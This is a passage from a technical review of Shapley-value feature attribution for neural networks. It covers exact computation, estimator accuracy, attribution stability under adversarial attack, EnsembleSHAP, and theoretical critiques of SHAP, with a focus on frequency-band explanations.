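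For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the method found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds, although the players were the 64 cells of an 8 by 8 grid, which form more than $10^{19}$ coalitions. Boetius and colleagues explain that the network's output was constant across many coalitions. This is partly because the baseline was zero, which is black in MNIST. Most of a digit's image is black, and removing a black cell changes nothing. The calculation took 512 rounds. At the standard setting of 4,096 splits per round, this makes about 2.1 million splits, roughly the number needed to go through every coalition of 21 players. The effective size of the problem may therefore have been closer to $2^{21}$ than to $2^{64}$.

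Boetius and colleagues also ran the method on colour images, with up to two hours per image. Their CIFAR-10 network had two convolutional layers and classified 68.7% of test images correctly, so it was much shallower and less accurate than the networks in the robustness studies.

In principle, the method also suits frequency components, because a hybrid image depends linearly on which waves are present, as it does on which pixels are. The method isn't needed for I-ASIDE's eight bands, but it would be useful with a few dozen narrower ones if bound propagation could give tight bounds for a network as deep as a ResNet-50.

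### Checking the estimators against exact values

Exact values let researchers measure the errors of estimators directly. Boetius and colleagues tested Kernel SHAP and TreeMSR, which fits decision trees to sampled coalitions and then corrects for the trees' errors. They increased the number of samples until the graphics card ran out of memory, but neither estimator became as accurate as the verified values. A single run of either estimator was much faster than Verified SHAP but didn't show how large its error was. They repeated each run 100 times to measure the spread of the estimates, which took 346 seconds for Kernel SHAP on the Mushroom data. Verified SHAP found the exact values in 25 seconds.

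This comparison somewhat understates how well the estimators can perform. Ten repetitions would give a rough estimate of the spread and would take about 35 seconds on the Mushroom data. The memory limit applies only to a single run, so averaging many runs should remove most of the remaining error without needing more memory.

In a second test, LeverageSHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, as it had been on smaller problems. TreeMSR's accuracy varied a lot between datasets. In tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, a closely related tree-based method was the most accurate on two deep networks but did poorly on a cancer dataset. So an estimator's accuracy on one network is only weak evidence that it will be accurate on another.

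On HarsanyiNet, Deep SHAP's values were off by 0.701, 1.311 and 0.758 for the Census, Yeast and TV news data, compared with 0.270, 0.467 and 0.526 for FastSHAP. Deep SHAP's errors may be larger here than on an ordinary network, because HarsanyiNet's gates multiply signals together and Deep SHAP treats a network as a chain of simpler operations. They are still a reason for caution about the studies that used Deep SHAP to detect attacks and repair networks, since those studies did not compare its values with exact ones.

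None of these tests covers a standard image network with hundreds of players, such as the 256 frequency patches in the 2022 study. For such networks, the best available check is to repeat the sampling and see how much the values change.

### Ordinary and attacked images

Chen and colleagues also measured how much Shapley values change under attack. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with FGSM, a single-step attack, at a bound of 8/255, and calculated the Euclidean distance between each image's Shapley values before and after the attack.

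| Network | Accuracy on attacked images (%) | Distance between Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| HarsanyiNet | 13.83 | 1.44 |
| ResNet-18 | 8.21 | 1.50 |

They conclude that HarsanyiNet's values are about as stable as the ResNet's, or slightly more so. The claim that they are more stable is doubtful, because HarsanyiNet's values were exact while the ResNet-18's were estimated from 1,000 samples, and random errors increase the distance between two sets of values. If these errors were as large as in the CIFAR-10 sampling test on HarsanyiNet, and the ResNet also had 256 players, they would account for about 0.04 of the 0.06 difference. The two networks may also have outputs on different scales, which would change the distances even if the values were equally stable.

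A more basic difficulty is that Shapley values have to change if the output does. With a fixed baseline, they add up to the output minus a constant, so if an attack changes the output by $D$, the values of $n$ players must move by a distance of at least $|D|/\sqrt n$. With 256 players, a fall of 16 in the logit requires a distance of at least 1, however good the attribution method is. The attack fooled the ResNet-18 on more images, so part of the ResNet-18's larger distance may reflect a larger change in output.

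### Separating the attribution from the network

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the way attribution methods are usually tested for stability. The test changes an image slightly, checks that the predicted class is still the same, and treats any large change in the attributions as a fault of the method. But the network's confidence may have changed sharply even if the class has not. In that case the attributions should change too, and the test wrongly counts a weakness of the network against the method.

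They propose to count an altered image $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ only if it is close to $x$ and also gets nearly the same logit $F_y$ for the predicted class:

$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\qquad \|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho$$

Their metric, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the attributions $g$ of the original and those of its similar images:

$$\text{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\bigl[\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|_2\bigr]$$

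A lower score means a more stable method. Random noise is a poor way to find similar images. In one example, the network misclassified about half of the images altered with noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of up to 0.06. Kiourti and colleagues instead train a generative adversarial network (GAN) for each image. Its generator produces images, and another part is trained to distinguish them from copies of the original. Extra terms in the training objective control the logit and keep the predicted class the same. They conclude from tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays that OSR captures the stability of attribution methods better than existing metrics.

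The objection is sound, but the procedure doesn't fully answer it. As published, the logit term penalises images whose logit has fallen by less than $\delta$, but not those whose logit has fallen by more. This pushes the generator outside the range the definition allows. Kiourti and colleagues also choose a large $\delta$, reasoning that the requirement to keep the same class already limits the change. With a large enough $\delta$, the logit condition has no effect, and the test again accepts images on which the network's confidence has changed a lot.

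Two images with identical logits can have different exact Shapley values. Take a linear model with output $10a+10b$ and a baseline of zero. The inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) both give an output of 10, but their exact Shapley values are (5, 5) and (6, 4). Even a method that computes Shapley values exactly therefore gets an OSR above zero, and the score rises with the steepness of the model. This makes OSR better suited to comparing attribution methods on the same network than to comparing one method across networks.

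### Attacks that hide from the explanation

An attacker may also want the explanation to stay the same. An explanation-preserving attack changes a few features to cause a wrong prediction while keeping their importance scores low, so the explanation doesn't reveal the change. A model's developer can also deliberately build it to mislead SHAP. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) offers a guarantee against explanation-preserving attacks for classifiers that take a vote over random subsets of the input.

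Such a classifier repeatedly picks $k$ of the $d$ features at random, for example $k$ words of a text, masks the rest, and runs a base model on the result. It then returns the most frequent label. Developers use this design to defend against attacks that change a limited number of features, including attempts to get language models to answer harmful requests. Ordinary Shapley estimates are impractical for it because one explanation may need 1,000 or more altered inputs, each requiring perhaps 1,000 runs of the base model, for a total of about a million runs.

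EnsembleSHAP uses the votes that the classifier has already collected. Each subset $z$ that voted for the winning label $\hat y$ gives $1/k$ of a vote to each of its members, so the score of feature $i$ is

$$\alpha_i=\frac1k\Pr\bigl(i\in z\ \text{and}\ h(z)=\hat y\bigr)=\frac1d\Pr\bigl(h(z)=\hat y\mid i\in z\bigr)$$

where $h$ is the base model. This adds about 0.03 seconds to the classification.

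Wang and Jia show that EnsembleSHAP scores rank features in the same order as the Shapley values of the vote, but the scores are not themselves Shapley values. They add up to the winning label's share of the vote and treat interchangeable features equally, but Wang and Jia drop the linearity and null player axioms. Suppose a text has four words, each subset contains three, and the base model chooses "harmful" over "harmless" whenever it sees the first word. "Harmful" then wins three quarters of the votes, and EnsembleSHAP scores the first word 0.25 and the others 0.167 each. In Wang and Jia's definition of the game, coalitions too small to fill a subset get a random guess, so the Shapley values are 0.313 for the first word and −0.021 for each of the others. EnsembleSHAP gives those three words substantial positive scores even though their Shapley values are slightly negative.

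The guarantee is that if an attacker changes the prediction by altering a small number of features, the altered features will be among those with the highest scores. Earlier guarantees mostly concerned attacks that change the explanation but not the prediction. Counting votes shows why a guarantee is possible. Subsets without any altered feature vote as before, so if a wrong label's share of the votes rises from 20% to 50%, at least 30% of all subsets must contain an altered feature and vote for that label. The altered features therefore have a combined score of at least $0.3/k$. With 100 words, subsets of $k = 15$ words and three altered words, the combined score is at least 0.02, so at least one altered word must score about 0.0067 or more, compared with an average of 0.005 across all words.

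This protection depends on how many features the attacker changes, not on how much it changes each one. An attack such as PGD can change almost every pixel by a small amount, so nearly every subset contains altered pixels and the protection is lost. Treating frequency components as the features wouldn't help, because changing even one pixel alters every Fourier coefficient of the image.

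## What a Shapley value does not establish about a network

Even if every Shapley value in these studies were exact, with no error from sampling or other approximations, the values would correctly divide the payoff of a particular game but might not show how the network works or how it would respond to an attack. Most of the published objections use small tables of features as examples, but they apply to frequency bands too.

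### One network, many games

The axioms don't determine which game to build from a network. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several games that researchers have built from models, each with its own Shapley values.

An axiom can hold for the game but fail for the model. In one published example, a model outputs $y^2$ and ignores its other input, $x$. Nearly all the data consist of the points $(x,y)=(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ in equal numbers, plus a very rare point $(5,5)$. The output at the rare point is 25, and the average output is about 2.5. Under the conditional value function, knowing either $x=5$ or $y=5$ is enough to identify the rare point. Whichever feature is added first raises the value by about 22.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets about 11.25. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because $x$ changes the value of coalitions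 in the game even though it never affects the model's output.

Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to real data on diabetes progression. The model ignored seven of its ten features, yet here too the conditional method gave those seven some credit. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, every patient's values became unique and all ten features got identical credit.

They solve this by stating the axioms for the model instead of the game. They prove that, apart from some technicalities, the fixed-baseline Shapley value is the only attribution for a given baseline that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null player axiom and two further conditions. The first is that changing a feature's units or zero point must not change its credit. The second is that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature must not lower its credit.

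But replacing the last condition with another reasonable one gives a different method, integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For the function $(a+b)^3$ with $a=5$, $b=1$ and a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36. Sundararajan and Najmi also compare the methods on the function $\min(a,b)$, but they print incorrect Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. The correct values are 0.5 each, because the output stays at 0 until both features are present and they share the final output of 1 equally.

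They also found a gap in the argument that made SHAP popular. Lundberg and Lee's three properties don't uniquely determine the Shapley value unless one also requires symmetry. A rule that always adds the features in the same order and credits each one with the resulting change in the model's output also satisfies all three.

Even the choice of payoff can reverse a ranking of frequency bands. The table gives invented scores for a network that receives only some of an image's low (L), middle (M) and high (H) bands.

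| Bands present | Probability of the correct class | Logarithm of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| H | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| L and M | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| H and M | 0.6 | −0.51 |

With three players, the Shapley value of L minus that of H is the average of $v(L)-v(H)$ and $v(LM)-v(HM)$. With probabilities as the payoff, H's value is larger by 0.046. With logarithms, L's is larger by 1.06. Chen, Ren and Yan probably used probabilities, and I-ASIDE uses logarithms, so the two studies could rank the bands of the same network differently even if both are correct. A claim that a network relies mostly on low frequencies is more convincing if it holds for both payoffs.

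### What removing a frequency does to a picture

Deciding what should replace an absent feature is harder. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call this choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), because marginal values depend on unnatural inputs and conditional values can credit features the model ignores.

Unnatural inputs are a particular problem for frequencies because of how waves form an edge. A row of pixels that alternates between dark (−1) and bright (+1) stretches is the sum

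$$\frac{4}{\pi}\Bigl(\sin t+\frac{\sin 3t}{3}+\frac{\sin 5t}{5}+\cdots\Bigr)$$

All these waves cross zero in the same direction at $t=0$, and this phase alignment produces the sharp jump. Removing every wave above some cutoff blurs the jump and leaves ripples on both sides of it. The largest ripple overshoots by about 9% of the jump, almost regardless of the cutoff. For an edge between brightness levels of 50 and 150, that is about 9 steps out of 255, slightly more than the usual attack limit of 8 on CIFAR-10. The ripples may affect the network's output even though nobody designed them to fool it, and the Shapley value of the missing band then includes this effect.

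Scattered gaps in the spectrum are worse because each wave covers the whole image. Removing a wave is equivalent to adding its negative, which puts faint stripes across the sky as well as the horse. In the 2022 study, a typical coalition lacked many of the 256 frequency patches, so the network's input was a picture covered in overlapping stripes.

When a missing frequency band is filled with waves from another photograph, those waves don't line up with the ones that remain. The network may score low on this hybrid image because it needs the missing band, or only because it can't handle misaligned waves.

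Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show how badly unnatural inputs can distort explanations. They generated data with 20 features that normally agreed with one another, apart from some noise. In 1% of cases, the first five features disagreed with the rest. A tree-based detector identified these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the five largest Shapley values. With the marginal value function, which fills in absent features with values from random examples, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The errors arose because mixing ordinary examples created combinations that looked like outliers. The conditional value function produced far fewer errors.

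### Keeping the inputs natural

Frye and colleagues' simplest solution is to train a second network to predict the original network's output for the complete input when some features are masked. The original network then never processes a hybrid. On handwritten digits, the average squared difference between a coalition's estimated value and the output for the complete input was 0.0448 when they borrowed pixels at random and 0.0121 with the second network. This difference can't reach zero because part of an image doesn't fully determine the output.

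They tested the method on pixels, but it should also work on frequencies. The second network would take images with frequency bands removed, while the original would take only whole images. The same error measure could also show whether filling a missing band with zeros or with frequency components from other images comes closer to the conditional value.

*Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) takes a related approach to a network that recognises radar images. It uses an image generator, StyleGAN, to translate between each image and a short list of numbers that describes it. Those numbers don't correspond to frequency bands, so this method wouldn't show which frequencies a network uses.

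A band the network does not use can get as large a Shapley value as the band it does use. Suppose a network uses only the low band, but the low band's contents can be worked out from the high band. The network's average output is 0.1 with no bands present and 0.9 with either or both. Each band then gets a Shapley value of 0.4, even though changing the high band would not affect the network's output.

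Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage, and their argument is good when the aim is to detect discrimination. They trained a network to predict income, then trained it further with a penalty for any direct effect of a person's sex. The new network still made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, presumably because other features revealed the same information. The marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero even though the predictions had barely changed. The conditional values for the two networks remained similar.

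The same property is a weakness in studying adversarial robustness. Two networks that give the same outputs on all natural images have the same conditional Shapley values, however differently they respond to attacks. Frye and colleagues also show that as a model approaches the true probabilities of the labels, its conditional values come to depend only on the data. Conditional values could therefore show little difference between a standard network and a robust one if both were very accurate on ordinary images. Zeroing or borrowing waves tests a network on unnatural images, but not on the ones an attacker would choose.

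Conditional values also depend on how many players share the same information. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of a feature. Suppose band A is worth 0.2 alone, band B 0.4 alone, and the two together 1. Their Shapley values are 0.4 and 0.6. If B is split into two bands that each carry all its information, A's value rises to 0.467 and each new band gets 0.267, even though the network and its predictions have not changed.

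Correlated features also make rankings unreliable across training runs. If two equally accurate networks rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no single ranking can match both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses this kind of conflict to prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and includes a computer-checked version of the proof. Frequency bands in photographs are often correlated, and Chen, Ren and Yan's main comparison used only one standard and one adversarially trained network. Averaging over several training runs would show which differences between bands are consistent.

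### Equal credit for unequal factors

Kumar and colleagues identify another problem that remains even when all the features are independent. If a game's value is zero until every player is present, all players get equal Shapley values, as in the earlier example of the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with a baseline of zero. The table shows the result for factors of very different sizes.

| Factor | Value | Shapley value | Change in the product if the factor rises by 0.05 |
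|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 10 | 1/3 | 0.005 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1/3 | 0.05 |
| $x_3$ | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.5 |

The three factors receive equal credit, but the product is a hundred times as sensitive to a small change in $x_3$ as to the same change in $x_1$. If the factors were the strengths of three frequency components, an attacker would target the weakest one, and the Shapley values would not show this. A network that recognises an edge only when several waves occur together may behave somewhat like this product.

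The equal shares have some justification, because removing any one of the three factors would make the output zero. But the shares also depend on the baseline. If each factor had a baseline of 1, the Shapley values would be 4.95, 0 and −4.95, which at least distinguish the large factor from the small one.

Replacing the absent waves with waves from other photographs, rather than with zeros, would not necessarily help, though. Kumar and colleagues show that the shares are also equal if the absent factors are independent and average to zero. Fourier coefficients average close to zero over many photographs, because the crests of a given wave fall in different places from one photograph to the next. If a network multiplied these coefficients, waves from other photographs would therefore give much the same equal shares as zeros. The result would be different if the network multiplied the strengths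 of the waves, which can't be negative and so don't average to zero.

### From credit to the effect of a small change

A positive Shapley value does not establish that increasing the feature would increase the output, though many people read it that way. Kumar and colleagues give the counterexample of a model that outputs $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at $x=1$ is 2, so $x$, the only feature, gets a Shapley value of 2. But 2 is the model's maximum output, so any change to $x$ would lower it.

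Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn such examples into a general result. Suppose someone wants to know which of two ways a model behaves near an input, for instance whether its output rises or falls as one feature increases, and has only the feature's attribution to go on. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly switching to the second when that is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is that

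$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves a half for each, so in this worst-case sense the attribution is no better than guessing.

The theorem applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency axiom. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values with a fixed or marginal baseline satisfy both conditions. The theorem doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, which violate linearity because they can credit a feature that the model ignores.

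There are also two assumptions about the setting:

- The baseline must include values of the feature outside the range of small changes in question.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour within that range with a simple bent line outside it.

Ordinary networks built from $\max(0,\cdot)$ units are rich enough if they are reasonably large.

A model $f$ with one feature shows why the theorem holds. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, the feature's Shapley value is $f(1)-f(0)$. With $f(1)=1$ and $f(0)=0.5$, the value is 0.5 whether $f$ is rising, falling or flat around 1, because $f$ can bend anywhere between 0 and 1. The proof for many features uses models that depend on only one of them, so linearity reduces the problem to this case.

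For frequency components, the assumption about the models still holds, because the Fourier transform is linear and a network of this kind is still of this kind when its inputs are Fourier coefficients. But the assumption about the baseline can fail for faint waves. On a 32 by 32 channel with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack with a bound of 8/255 can shift most single coefficients by up to about 20. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the typical size of a coefficient, excluding the one for average brightness, is only about 8, and high-frequency coefficients are much smaller. The attacker can then reach a baseline of zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. The Shapley value of a faint wave measures the effect of removing the wave, which an attacker could do, but not the effect of strengthening it or moving its crests, which may do far more damage.

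### Does this happen in trained networks?

The theorem is about the worst case, and training doesn't produce arbitrary functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks, ten for each of eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions could predict the direction of the effect or whether it would be unusually large. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. On tabular data, simpler methods based on the network's behaviour near the input, such as gradients, sometimes did much better.

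The image tests are weaker evidence against Shapley values in particular. They used convolutional networks for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, with single pixels as the features. Gradients and other local methods also performed near chance, so the difficulty may lie in predicting the effects of single pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues also approximated the SHAP values, by hiding groups of pixels. Nobody has yet repeated the test with frequency bands, which are much larger features.

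Some evidence also suggests that Shapley values carry useful information about attacks on trained networks. In the 2022 study, the part of a perturbation that fell on components with positive values did much more damage than the part that fell on components with negative values. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that training rules out many of the functions that would make Shapley values uninformative. One still has to test whether they are informative for a particular network.

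Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour directly by running the model on many altered inputs. If the output can change by at most $L$ times the change in a feature, and one wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, then $n$ random trials find it with a probability of at least

$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five trials are enough for a probability of 92%. The test produces no false positives, because it reports an effect only after finding one. But the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Ten features require about 20,000 trials, and testing the 514 separate waves of a CIFAR-10 channel would be infeasible.

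Gradient-based attacks such as PGD need less computation than random search because they use the gradient to choose a search direction. One can test whether a network is vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations by restricting the attack to that band, as several of the studies on low-frequency reliance did. If the attack succeeds, the network is vulnerable on that image, but a failure may only mean that the search missed a perturbation that works.

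### When irrelevant features get the credit

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to SHAP on logical grounds in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They look for the smallest sets of features that guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. They show that exact Shapley values can assign a nonzero value to an irrelevant feature and zero to a relevant one, even for the same prediction.

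Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) illustrate this in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* with a model of two binary features. They explain its output of 1 for the input (1, 1).

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of $x_2$. Absent features take both values equally often, so the coalition values are 0.75 with neither feature, 1 with $x_1$, 1.25 with $x_2$ and 1 with both. Feature $x_1$ adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature $x_2$ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

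Whether $x_2$ is irrelevant depends on how large a difference in output counts as a change. Létoffé and colleagues treat outputs as the same if they differ by at most 0.5, but their example fails with that tolerance. Changing $x_1$ alone moves the output from 1 to 1.5, which is within the tolerance, so fixing $x_2$ would also guarantee the prediction and $x_2$ would be relevant. Any smaller tolerance gives the result they describe.

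*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that yes-or-no functions with this problem exist for any number of variables. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, extend the argument to models with numerical outputs, including smooth ones whose output can change only at a limited rate. Limiting that rate is a common way to make networks robust, so a robust network can have the same problem. These proofs show that such models exist, but not how often the problem occurs in trained image networks.

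### A different value function

The critics have changed their diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) proposed that the problem arises because some sets of features should not count as coalitions. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* instead attributes the problem to the value function and keeps the Shapley formula. Its main replacement value function assigns a coalition 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example above, with a tolerance below 0.5, $x_1$ then gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that with this value function, a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses the same value function in an implementation.

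Computing the new scores is NP-hard even for some simple logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also tried a version that takes less computation, in which a coalition's value is the share of possible inputs that keep the same prediction. They tested it on six decision trees from earlier work on the problem. The standard SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times across 112 inputs, and the simpler version never did. This result is encouraging, but the simpler version lacks the guarantee that comes with the new scores, and the trees weren't chosen to represent ordinary models.

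One can also defend the original scores as measuring something different. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets of features as two equally valid standards for an explanation. Shapley values describe average effects over many inputs, while a minimal sufficient set contains the features that are enough for one prediction. In the example, $x_2$ matters a great deal when $x_1$ is 0, and the Shapley value includes that case in its average. This defence is fair if the reader knows what the score measures, but it doesn't help someone who takes a value of 0 to mean that changing the feature can't affect the prediction.

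The corrected scores would need a further change to work for frequency bands. If absent bands can take any values, a strong enough pattern in almost any band could probably change a network's answer. Only the full set of bands would then guarantee the prediction, so every band would get the same share, as in the product example.

Limiting the changes to the size of an adversarial attack would make the scores more useful. A coalition of bands could be worth 1 if no attack of that size on the other bands changes the predicted class, and 0 otherwise. If attacks had to change the high band to succeed, that band would get all the credit. If they had to change both the low and the high band, those two would get half each. If attacking any single band were enough, all the bands would get equal shares. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on a standard ImageNet network worked in every band they tried, which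 suggests that this last case may be common.

With eight bands, this calculation would take up to 255 attacks per image, one for each set of bands the attacker may change. It could use actual attacked images instead of pictures with missing bands. But each value of 1 would depend on a failed attack, so the scores would be exact only if one could prove that no successful attack exists.
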